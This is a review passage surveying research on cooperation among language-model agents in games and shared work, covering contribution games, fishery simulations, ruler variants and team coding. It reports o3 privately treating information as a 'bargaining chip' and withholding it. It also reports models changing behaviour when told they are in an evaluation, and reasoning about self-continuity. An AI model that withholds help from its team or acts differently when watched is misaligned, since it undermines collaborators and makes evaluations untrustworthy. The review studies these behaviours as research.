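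In the six-player game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, two models with the same 100% success rate contributed very different amounts. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game. But Gemini's players almost always contributed exactly 2 units a round and expected to keep 20 of their 40 units, while Grok's contributed far more than necessary and kept 5.

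Contributions made after the group has reached its target measure waste more directly. When the other five players always contributed 4, Grok contributed 16.2 units per game after the group reached the target, Qwen 8.1, Claude 1.1, and Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna none. The prompt did not show the running total, so each model had to add up the contributions itself. Some of the waste may come from addition errors, which researchers could check by displaying the total.

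Overpayment can also serve as insurance, so a contribution that is wasteful among copies of one model may be prudent with unfamiliar partners. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When Qwen took one of the six seats and Gemini took the other five, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok, which contribute more than the exact share, could still reach the target with Qwen in one seat.

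### Making the resource scarce

GovSim-SelfGovern, the altered fishery in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, changes how many agents the lake can feed. Five agents still fish for up to 12 rounds, but each now needs 7 units per round, or 35 for the group. An agent that catches less draws on its savings. If its savings can't cover the shortfall, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

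In half the runs, agents could also make laws. They wrote each law as a short program, saw the results of a trial run, and then voted on the law. A law that won a majority stayed in force and could limit catches, move savings between agents, or expel a member. Eight models played five runs each under each condition, so each figure in the table covers 40 runs. "Intact" means the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

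| Lake's capacity | Largest sustainable catch | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 at the end | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 at the end | 0% | 2.5% |

Only the first level leaves much room for models to differ. The third level shows a floor effect, since none of the 40 groups without laws came through intact. The benefit of laws at the first level is also uncertain, because the difference of 30 runs against 21 is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

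The second level tests planning as much as restraint. The lake can supply exactly what five agents need, averaged over the game, but only if they save some of the early surplus for later. A well-meaning group that miscalculates will therefore starve just as a greedy one does.

At the third level, the lake can eventually feed only four agents. All five can survive only if the group saved resources earlier or gets them from outside. Otherwise, the group has to expel someone or let someone starve.

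Two interventions at this level raised intact survival from 1 of 40 runs (2.5%) to 11 (27.5%). One gave the models extended reasoning, and the other gave the group a treasury of 100 units. At its lowest capacity, the lake falls 7 units short of the group's needs each round, so the treasury could cover the gap for all 12 rounds. However, the agents had to pass a law before they could use any of it.

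Extended reasoning and the treasury produced equal scores in different ways. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members. With the treasury, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members by redistributing resources, and only one removed anybody. "Intact" survival still counts a group that expels members as a success, because nobody starves. Reporting the number of members left alongside the survival rate would show the difference. Averaged over all 40 runs, 1.40 agents remained at the end with the treasury and 0.82 with extended reasoning.

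Voting explains much of the failure without these interventions. Across all three levels, laws whose trial run named a victim made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those laws passed. The researchers took a law that one group had passed and put versions of it to new votes. Models approved the expulsion 8.3% of the time when the trial run named the victim, but 54.7% when the expulsion would happen only in some later round. When one agent could enact laws without a vote, intact survival was 15%, not clearly different from the 2.5% with majority voting.

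The survival score therefore depends both on how well agents share a scarce resource and on how the ballot presents an expulsion. Whether expelling a member should count as cooperation at all is a moral question, so it cannot be decided from the score.

### Removing help and adding leaders

GovSim's agents normally discuss their catches, and Piatti and colleagues saw more overuse when they could not. But agents that cannot talk lose the chance to share a calculation of the safe catch, as well as the chance to make promises or criticise each other.

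Removing the hint that states the sustainable catch has a similar problem, because the change mostly tests whether a model can work out the number alone.

A hint can also hold contributions down. The prompt in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* twice suggests an equal split. When the researchers deleted those phrases, no model contributed less. Gemini still contributed 20 units, an amount that can be worked out from the target. Qwen's contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7, and Grok's rose from 35.1 to 40, all it had. Qwen's groups then reached the target, but they earned less than before because they contributed more than necessary.

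*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder version of GovSim with and without elected leaders. Eight agents harvest for six cycles, and the remaining stock is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling. GPT-4o had survived every run of the original fishery, but it survived none of the harder runs without a leader. It survived 63% of runs when elected leaders proposed a policy for each cycle.

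The comparison overstates the effect of elections, because the groups also differed in their members' personalities. In a group of eight, four agents were candidates with personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive, while a group without leaders had only neutral members. When Faulkner and colleagues tested leaders who held office without an election, groups survived 90% of the time under a prosocial leader and never under a competitive one. The leader's personality therefore matters a great deal even without an election. Elections may still help by keeping competitive candidates out of office, since those candidates often received no votes.

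### A ruler who can take everything

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* keeps the resource the same and varies one agent's power. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever remains after each round doubles, up to $120. In the first version, each agent can take up to $30 per round. In the second, a boss moves last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. In the third, a king moves last and can take everything left. In the fourth, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The same model plays every role, with five runs per version.

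| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Among equals, five of the six models reach the maximum survival rate. With a king, survival falls by an average of 76.7% relative to each model's rate among equals, and four models drop to zero.

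Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain why groups collapse. In separate questions about the game, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, yet its groups collapsed in the first round under a king. All six models also did well when asked to choose between a quick gain and a larger total over several rounds.

However, scores from games with a king mainly reflect how the model plays the king. Across the six models, the pool collapsed sooner when the king took a larger share of what was left, with a correlation of −0.93. Three restrained subjects cannot save a pool that the king empties. To measure how a model behaves as a subject, researchers would need to give every group the same scripted king.

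Even the tie among equals depends partly on which score is used. Taking $3 earns an agent 1 point, while leaving it in the pool earns each of the four agents 0.75, or 3 points in total. The group therefore earns most if nobody takes anything. GPT-4o's groups earned 1,052 points and Llama's earned 920, although both survived every run. The study's efficiency score instead ranks Llama higher, at 1.00 to GPT-4o's 0.81, because it rewards taking as much as the pool can replace.

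### Scores with no obvious maximum

In a donor game, a player gives up part of its resources and another player receives a multiple of the gift. Players carry their resources into the next round, so gains compound. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had successive generations of language models play such a game and gave them information about how recipients had treated others. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with more resources than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. These models are all old now, so the result is of historical interest.

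Compounding spreads scores out. Suppose recipients get twice what donors give, and in each round half the players, holding half of the resources, donate. If donors give a share g of what they have, the total grows by a factor of 1 + g/2 per round. After 12 rounds it is about 15 times its starting value when g is 50%, 86 times when g is 90%, and 130 times when g is 100%. Raising g from 90% to 100% therefore increases the final total by about half.

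The range of possible scores is very wide, but it still has a maximum, which players reach by always giving everything. Copies of an unconditional giver would therefore get the maximum score, as copies of *always cooperate* do in the prisoner's dilemma. Compounding also magnifies the effect of luck, because an early mistake reduces every later total. Reporting the average growth per round would make the scores easier to compare.

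Results from evolving groups also depend on the selection rule. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* describes a 2026 study by Vallinder, Hughes and others in which models' prompts evolved. Selection between individuals drove the prompts towards defection, while selection between groups kept them prosocial.

### A graded series of settings

The results with a boss and a king show why several levels of difficulty are better than one hard level. Five models tie at 100% in the easiest version, and four tie at 0% in the hardest. Across all four versions, though, each of the six models has a different set of scores. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, for example, match in three versions but differ by 100 percentage points in the one with a boss.

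Five runs are enough to detect a gap of that size but not the smaller ones. Llama's 40% with a boss is two successes in five, which could easily differ from GPT-4o-mini's zero by chance. Extra runs are most useful at the levels where a model's score is between the extremes, because its behaviour is changing there.

The steps in difficulty also have to be small enough to show where groups begin to fail. In GovSim-SelfGovern, intact survival without laws drops from 52.5% to 5% in one step, so most of that information lies between the two levels. Lakes with constant capacities of 90 and 80 would fill part of the gap. They could sustain catches of 45 and 40, still more than the 35 that five agents need, so no group would have to sacrifice a member.

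A single hard setting also makes it difficult to tell why models fail, because harder games usually need more calculation. With a series of increasingly hard settings, researchers can ask arithmetic questions at every level and check whether models start getting them wrong where cooperation breaks down. If they do, the setting may be testing calculation. If a model still answers correctly after its group has started to collapse, as GPT-4o-mini did, something other than arithmetic is the cause.

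## How can willingness to cooperate be told apart from understanding the game?

A model may defect because it puts its own payoff first or because it has misread the rules. When o1 free-rode in the public goods game, its contributions alone could not show which. Cooperation can also have several causes, including skill, a trained habit of politeness, or recognising a famous game and repeating an answer from the training data. To tell these apart, researchers remove one possible cause at a time, such as the cost of helping or the familiar wording, and check whether behaviour changes.

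### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game that is not a social dilemma, because nobody gains by being selfish. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds in a company where 100 pieces of information are spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces and earns $10,000. A public directory shows who holds each piece. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like, and the sender keeps a copy. An agent's revenue depends only on the tasks it submits, so sending a piece neither helps nor hurts the sender. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

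The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because the pieces spread over time and later tasks need fewer requests. Yadav and colleagues treat this average as perfect play. Since a simple program can reach it, a low score can't be explained by the task being impossible.

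The best of the eight models, all from 2025, was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 79% of perfect play. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, while the more capable o3 reached only 17%. The correlation between tasks completed and general capability, as measured by a public chatbot ranking, was 0.16. But with only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is firmer evidence that a more capable model can complete fewer tasks, because o3 averaged 34 tasks (±3) and o3-mini averaged 103 (±17).

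### Failing to share or failing to act

A group may complete few tasks because its agents don't ask for information, don't share it, or don't submit finished work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece of information for every agent, so the agents only decided what to share and when to submit. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the number completed under perfect play.

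| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both scored poorly when no actions were automated. Gemini did well once the system requested information on its behalf, so its main failure was not asking. o3 did well only when the system shared information on its behalf, so it could ask and submit but did not reliably send what others needed.

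The separation between willingness and understanding is not clean, however. Automating requests should give agents more chances to share, yet o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%. Its agents answered 76% of requests, down from 95%, and submitted 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, also down from 95%. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests but finished half as many tasks. The many automatic messages may have distracted both models, in which case this condition tests attention as well as willingness.

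Two further changes were meant to address the two kinds of failure. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent raised o3 from 34 tasks to 100, which is consistent with it having been unwilling to share without a reward. Explaining the best policy in three steps raised it only to 63. But the same three steps helped GPT-5-mini more than the bonus did (157 tasks against 137), although the automation experiment had suggested that GPT-5-mini's problem was sharing. A bonus also draws attention to sharing, so even o3's improvement does not prove that it had been unwilling to share without one.

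### Checks on understanding

GT-HarmBench includes a more direct check. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on its scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from entries in a public list of AI risks, and asked most of the models to name the type of game and find its Nash equilibrium. The models reached the highest total payoff in 47% of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 61% of all scenarios. The last two columns of the table show how often both copies of a model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, first when they read a story and then when they saw only a table of payoffs.

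| Model | Named the game | Found the equilibrium | Cooperated, story | Cooperated, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 87% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 47% | 84% | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63% | 64% | 13% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 16% | 77% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash understood almost every game and rarely cooperated, so confusion does not explain its low score. Llama 3.2 3B identified the games less often than random guessing among six types would, so its 77% score is not a sign of strategic skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of a model understanding the incentive to defect and usually cooperating anyway.

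Comprehension questions also have limits. A model may name the game because it has read many descriptions of it, and a correct answer to a separate question does not show that the model used that knowledge when it chose its move. Still, since *always cooperate* gets a perfect score on these prisoner's dilemmas, a cooperation score should at least come with evidence that the model can understand the game.

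Simple programs provide another comparison. Two players who choose at random both cooperate 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B fall below that, so they are choosing to defect rather than guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98%, almost the same as *always cooperate*. Fontana and colleagues used a scripted partner, *always defect*, to check whether models used the game's history, since defection is the only sensible reply to that strategy.

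Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested the game itself with a simple program, a conditional cooperator. Over ten rounds of a public goods game, the program's contributions fell from 48% to 7% of its points, much as people's do. Only one of eleven small language models showed a similar decline. The program played under the same rules, so the rules do not explain why the other ten models did not show this decline.

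Differences in general strategic skill also seem too small to explain differences in cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* studied 25 models and found that those from different developers behaved increasingly alike in competitive games, while their cooperation rates continued to differ widely.

### The same game as a story and as a table

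When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed 14 models only payoffs and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 29% to 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 went from cooperating in 98% of games to cooperating in none.

Unlike the tables, the stories describe the stakes and leave out the numbers. A third version kept the story and added the payoffs, which helps to separate the effects of these two differences. Across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (a game in which mutual aggression is the worst result for both players), adding the numbers lowered the share of socially best outcomes by 10.6 percentage points on average. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed when the numbers were added but cooperated far less when the story was removed, so the story itself accounts for most of their cooperation.

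Removing the story did not make every model uncooperative in every game. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates, but the worst if they don't. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best outcome more often with only the payoff table (90%) than with the story (70%). It seems to follow the payoffs when it has nothing else to consider. With a story, it may also be weighing harm to people whom the players' payoffs leave out, such as civilians in an arms race. Its cooperation there could be a sound judgement about those people or a trained response to serious-sounding situations, and the score is the same either way.

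GT-HarmBench also has 28 "No Conflict" scenarios, in which one choice is best for each player and for both together. Almost every model got all of them right when they were written as stories, so the models could at least follow the format and did not pick harmful options for no reason. With bare payoffs, however, Llama 3.2 3B got all 28 wrong. Self-interest therefore doesn't explain why it also defected in every bare prisoner's dilemma, since a selfish player would have chosen correctly in "No Conflict". The model also matched its copy in every pure coordination game. Always picking the same letter would explain all three results.

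### Memorised answers

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may answer from memory. The usual precaution is to hide the name. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) labelled the moves J and F, and Gao and Raffo used colours. But a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs, particularly the standard 3, 0, 5 and 1.

Changing the payoffs is a better test. *FAIRGAME* (2025) compared harsh, conventional and mild versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every model it tested defected more under the harsh payoffs and cooperated more under the mild ones, so the models were not just repeating a fixed answer. However, all three versions were prisoner's dilemmas, in which the payoffs favor the textbook answer.

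To tell the two apart, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a ten-round game so that cooperation was the better move in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the last round is the standard move in the ordinary game, but here it only lost points, so the model was probably reproducing a familiar pattern. Three of the ten models with usable results defected at the end in this way.

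Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the game, whether they recognised it. Their answers did not predict any of the behaviour measured, so asking a model whether it knows a game is a poor substitute for changing the payoffs.

Some choices depend on how the prompt is laid out rather than on memory or motive. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order and changed nothing else, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell from 85% to about 27%. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the text describing a player's character significantly changed cooperation across four models. A researcher who had tested only one order or format could easily have mistaken the result for a disposition.

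A single average can hide such failures, as in a bargaining game where one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in Bin Tareaf's altered version the second player gets 40 points for rejecting, and so should reject anything less. Twelve models each faced the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only one, a small model trained for reasoning, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30, close to where people switch in the ordinary game, but accepted 33 and 37. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Someone who saw only its acceptance rate might call it generous, although it had not responded to the incentive at all.

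The switching points that Kundu and colleagues measured apply the same method to a social dilemma.

### Recognising a test

A model might also cooperate because it suspects that researchers are watching. The evidence for this is thin, and the most direct experiment found the opposite for two of its three models.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy. Each copy of a model earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits per round for its upkeep. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down permanently. The model chooses between packages that set the work and pay for both itself and another model. In one condition, Perrault and Wilder told the model in the prompt that this was an evaluation that would run many times, and that success meant a high average number of credits.

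GPT and GLM became much less generous under that prompt. Claude remained cooperative but began to value credits for its own copies more than credits for other models. The prompt included both the announcement of a test and a way of scoring it, so the models may have been responding to the score, as they would to any instruction to earn credits. A cleaner experiment would use one prompt that mentions an evaluation but not what it measures, and another that sets the same goal without mentioning an evaluation.

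Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Cobben and colleagues used another model for this search, and in only 9 of 2,666 samples did the reasoning show the model recognising a test and adapting to it. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such signs is weak evidence that it didn't. When Perrault and Wilder told models that they were in an evaluation, GLM referred to a test or simulation in only 46% of its responses and Claude in 29%. GPT did so in only 4 of 400 responses across all conditions.

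### Stated reasons

An agent's written reasoning seems to show its motives directly. Cobben and colleagues had a model classify the reasons in 12,255 samples of reasoning from four models, and its labels agreed well with those of two human experts. Maximising one's own payoff appeared as a reason 27 percentage points less often in games that ended in the best outcome than in other games, and concern for total welfare appeared 21 points more often.

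These differences are correlations, so they don't establish that the reasons cause good outcomes. The analysis pools models that differ in many ways. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned total welfare more than the other three models and also cooperated the most, but training could have produced the two habits separately. Each outcome also depends on both players, so a model can reason about the common good and still get a bad outcome.

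Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 private notes that agents wrote while choosing their actions for phrases such as "bargaining chip". They found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one note, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything. These notes and o3's strong results when sharing was automatic are together good evidence that it was bargaining, even though it had nothing to gain.

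The same search matched only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, although o3-mini finished even fewer tasks than o3 in the runs that supplied the notes (27 against 34). Either o3-mini withheld information without writing about it, or it failed for some other reason, and the search can't show which. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may write its reasons to justify a choice instead of to reach one.

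One way to check a stated reason is to change the fact it refers to and see whether the choice changes. Perrault and Wilder did this by telling models either that future partners would see their decisions or that the other model tended to spend its spare credits on video games. They measured how much of the resulting change in behaviour came from responses that gave that fact as a reason.

GLM's full reasoning was available, and it explained most of the changes in the model's behaviour. But GLM also treated the video-game player differently when dividing up preferred tasks, and its reasoning did not clearly explain why. GPT's developer supplies only summaries of the model's reasoning, and some changes in behaviour were almost entirely missing from them. A stated reason can therefore suggest what to test next, but a model may have a motive that it does not state.

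### Inferring motive from choices

Perrault and Wilder rely mainly on the models' choices. A model that helps only to earn a good reputation should help less when its choices are private. GPT valued other models' credits more when its decisions were public, so part of its cooperation was strategic. Claude behaved much the same in public and in private. It usually valued a credit for another model as highly as one for itself, which suggests concern for others or a general habit of helping.

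Another comparison changed only whether the prompt called the other model a "continuation" or a "fork" of the one making the choice. In both cases, it was an exact copy of the conversation so far. GPT was often willing to shut down so that a continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never for a fork. The practical benefits of helping were the same, so strategy can't explain the difference. GPT may act as if a continuation were itself, or the word may have prompted a different kind of answer. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' dispositions in this area change easily with the wording of the task.

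### Does motive matter if behaviour is robust?

Motive is worth studying because it helps to predict behaviour in untested situations. Suppose one model helps its copies because it cares about the group, and another helps them because they share its goals. Both cooperate while the copies' interests match their own, but only the first would continue if those interests diverged. Motive also affects how a developer might fix a failure to cooperate. An agent that doesn't know how to help might need clear instructions, while one that prefers not to help might need a different incentive or further training.

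The argument against trying to identify an agent's motives is that people are affected only by what it does. Perrault and Wilder accept this too, writing that for models with real influence "the behavior itself is ultimately what counts". An agent that shares information out of habit is as useful to a colleague as one that shares out of concern, as long as the habit lasts. And if one word in a prompt can reverse a model's choice, the model may not have a motive stable enough to be worth identifying.

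The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both need much the same experiments. Researchers learn about motive by varying how much the agent gives up by helping, the chance of being seen and the wording, and cooperation has to hold across these same variations to count as robust. Motive matters most where testing is impractical, for instance when an agent would gain a great deal from a single betrayal that nobody could detect. A developer can't safely stage many such cases in real use, so the decision to trust the agent has to rest partly on why it cooperated in earlier cases.

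## Do scores from games predict cooperation in real work?

Game scores predict some aspects of teamwork, but the evidence is limited and inconsistent. A score has predictive validity if it helps predict a result that matters outside the test, such as whether a team of agents finishes a project. A game can separate models well and still lack predictive validity. For example, changing only the units of the penalties moved Grok 4.20's cooperation rate across much of the scale, and a difference like that is unlikely to matter in a shared project.

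In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) directly tested the link between game scores and cooperation in real work. They had 41 open-weight models play six games, then had teams of the same models write scientific reports.

### Six games

The models came from twelve families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In each game, ten copies of a model played in two groups of five, normally for five rounds. Each model played each game 50 times.

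| Game | What each player chooses | Selfish benchmark | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort, 0 to 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Common pool | Tokens to take, 0 to 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Common pool with fines | Tokens to take, then fines for members of its own group | 10, no fines | 0 |
| Collective risk | Tokens to give per round, 0 to 10 | 0 | About 1 |
| O-Ring | Units to take from a shared pool, 0 to 10 | 0 | 6 |
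| Public goods | How to split 10 tokens between itself, its group and all players | Keep all | Give all to its group |

The common-pool game is a social dilemma because a token is worth 1 to a player who takes it, while a token left in the pool triples in value and is split equally among the ten players, who get 0.3 each. The weakest-link game is not a dilemma. Each player earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 10, and any player who chose a lower effort would earn less than that.

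In the O-Ring game, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, players take units from the pool to improve their own work. A group's output is the product of its five members' quality of work, so one careless player can ruin it. Nobody gets a reward unless both groups reach a set standard. If everyone takes 5 units, both groups fail and each player loses 5. If everyone takes 6, both groups succeed and each player earns 14. They also succeed if everyone takes 10, but each player earns only 10.

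The games differed greatly in difficulty. In the weakest-link game, 64% of play was close to the Pareto optimum (within a fifth of the scale), compared with only 2.4% in the public goods game and 0.5% in the common-pool game.

### Science reports on a shared budget

In the science task, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence to describe a dataset, build a statistical model, evaluate it and write a report. The topics included animal populations and faulty industrial sensors. The teams shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10, which shrank with all the text they read or wrote. If they ran out of money, the report stayed unfinished.

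Kumar and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they knew which findings were correct. GPT-5.4 mini graded each report for accuracy, quality (rigour and presentation) and completeness. The full set contained 17,388 runs across 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

The table shows how much higher or lower each grade is, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model scores one standard deviation higher on one game measure and the same on the others. The regression also adjusts for three tests of ability (following instructions, general knowledge and mathematics), model size, whether the model is a reasoning model, and other factors including budget, topic and team size.

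| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool, amount taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| Common pool with fines, amount taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk, contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring, amount taken | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods, given to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

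Models that took more in the O-Ring game wrote reports that scored lower on quality, accuracy and completeness. No other measure was related to all three grades in the same direction. For example, models that gave more in the public goods game wrote reports that scored higher on quality but lower on accuracy and completeness.

### What the easiest and hardest games added

The weakest-link game, where scores were closest to the ceiling, added little. Its association with accuracy amounts to less than a tenth of a point on the judge's original scale of 1 to 5. Part of the ceiling came from small models that chose large numbers in every game. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 1B chose an effort of at least 9.9 in the weakest-link game, where high effort is cooperative. They also took at least 9.5 of the 10 tokens available to them in the common pool, and gave about nine times as much as necessary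 in the collective risk game. Some larger models chose efforts as low as 6.1 but took much less from the common pool.

The common-pool game appears to have a floor effect if we count only near-optimal play. The regression instead uses the average number of tokens taken, which ranged from 4–5 for some larger models to nearly 10 for the small ones. This average can still distinguish between models that all fall far short of the optimum.

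The regression's largest coefficients are the hardest to interpret. Taking more from the ordinary common pool predicted much higher quality grades, while taking more when fines were possible predicted much lower ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's response to possible punishment matters more than how much it takes. But the two games are so alike that a model that takes a lot in one probably takes a lot in the other. That makes their effects hard to separate, which often produces large coefficients with opposite signs.

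Adding the two coefficients gives a more stable estimate. A model one standard deviation higher in both games would score about 0.13 higher on quality, 0.35 higher on completeness and 0.05 lower on accuracy. Greedier models thus produced more complete but slightly less accurate reports.

### Other explanations for the link

Kumar and colleagues treat taking less in the O-Ring game as saving a shared resource. But players also improve their work by taking units, and both groups fail if everyone takes fewer than 6. The coefficient does not distinguish a model that moves from 10 to 6, which saves units, from one that moves from 6 to 2, which risks making its group fail. High takers may also include the models that chose large numbers everywhere, in which case the game partly tests understanding.

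General ability could produce a similar link, because an agent needs to read instructions and do arithmetic in both the games and the science task. The three ability tests remove only the part of this overlap that they measure. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe their result as a predictive association and don't claim that game behaviour causes good or bad reports.

The comparison also rests on only 41 models, many of them closely related, because a model's game scores are the same in all its science runs. The regression has no separate term for each model, so after its adjustments it wrongly treats a model's 85 or so conditions as independent. If unmeasured differences between models made up a tenth of the remaining variation, the correct standard errors would be about three times as large. The O-Ring results would still be statistically significant, but the link between weakest-link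 effort and accuracy would not.

One part of the study is closer to an experiment because it compares each model with itself. Models played slightly closer to the optimum when asked to consider what the other players were thinking. In the science task, a similar instruction raised the completeness of their reports by 0.023 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. A small effect on the reports is not surprising, since the change in the games was also small. Still, this result gives little reason to expect that training a model to play better would improve its work.

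It is also unclear how far the results extend. Every team consisted of copies of one model, so the study didn't test how a model works with unfamiliar partners. It left out closed frontier models, partly so that the judges would never grade their own reports. The science task also involves little conflict of interest, because no agent keeps the money it saves or gains privately by spending more. A model's willingness to make sacrifices in a dilemma may matter more in work where agents have separate rewards.

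Games may still be useful for screening because they are quick to run. One run of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science run, and about 20 runs were enough for stable estimates. A developer choosing between small open-weight models could use the games to rule out those that play the same way whatever the rules, then test the rest on real work.

### Comparing a team with one agent

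Measuring cooperation directly in real work creates another problem, because a team's success also depends on its members' individual skill. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates skill from cooperation by also giving the same work to a single agent.

Their benchmark has 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two new features that are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. In the team version, each agent builds one feature in its own copy of the code and can send messages to the other. The researchers then merge the changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests. In the solo version, one agent builds both features.

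The table gives success rates calculated from the published counts. Retention is the share of solo performance that remains when two agents do the work, with ten difficulty levels weighted roughly equally.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 0.60 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 0.63 |
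| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 0.68 |

MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3-Coder-30B have equal team success, but the solo baseline shows that MiniMax is the better programmer and loses much more of its ability when it has to coordinate. Retention can also mislead when a model solves few tasks alone, because the model has little to lose. Qwen3-30B has the highest retention, but it solved only 41 tasks alone and 30 as a pair.

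Messages helped the agents avoid conflicting edits but didn't clearly raise any model's success rate. GPT-5, for example, succeeded in about 28% of tasks with or without messages. In one failed task, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines, but one reported the wrong default value for a new setting and the other didn't notice.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent acted as if it had not received information that its partner had clearly given. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and the other 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions. These look like failures of skill rather than selfishness, since an agent's own feature counted only if the whole task succeeded.

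However, the gap between solo and team results reflects more than cooperation. The solo agent can see both features and never has to merge two versions of the code, so part of the gap comes from working separately. The solo agent and the team can also differ in total effort. *MECoBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in simulated physical environments, controls for this by giving one agent and a pair the same total of 60 steps.

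Khatua and colleagues tested models from 2025, and coding agents have improved considerably since then. The success rates are therefore probably out of date, and the gap may have changed too.

### Tracing which actions helped

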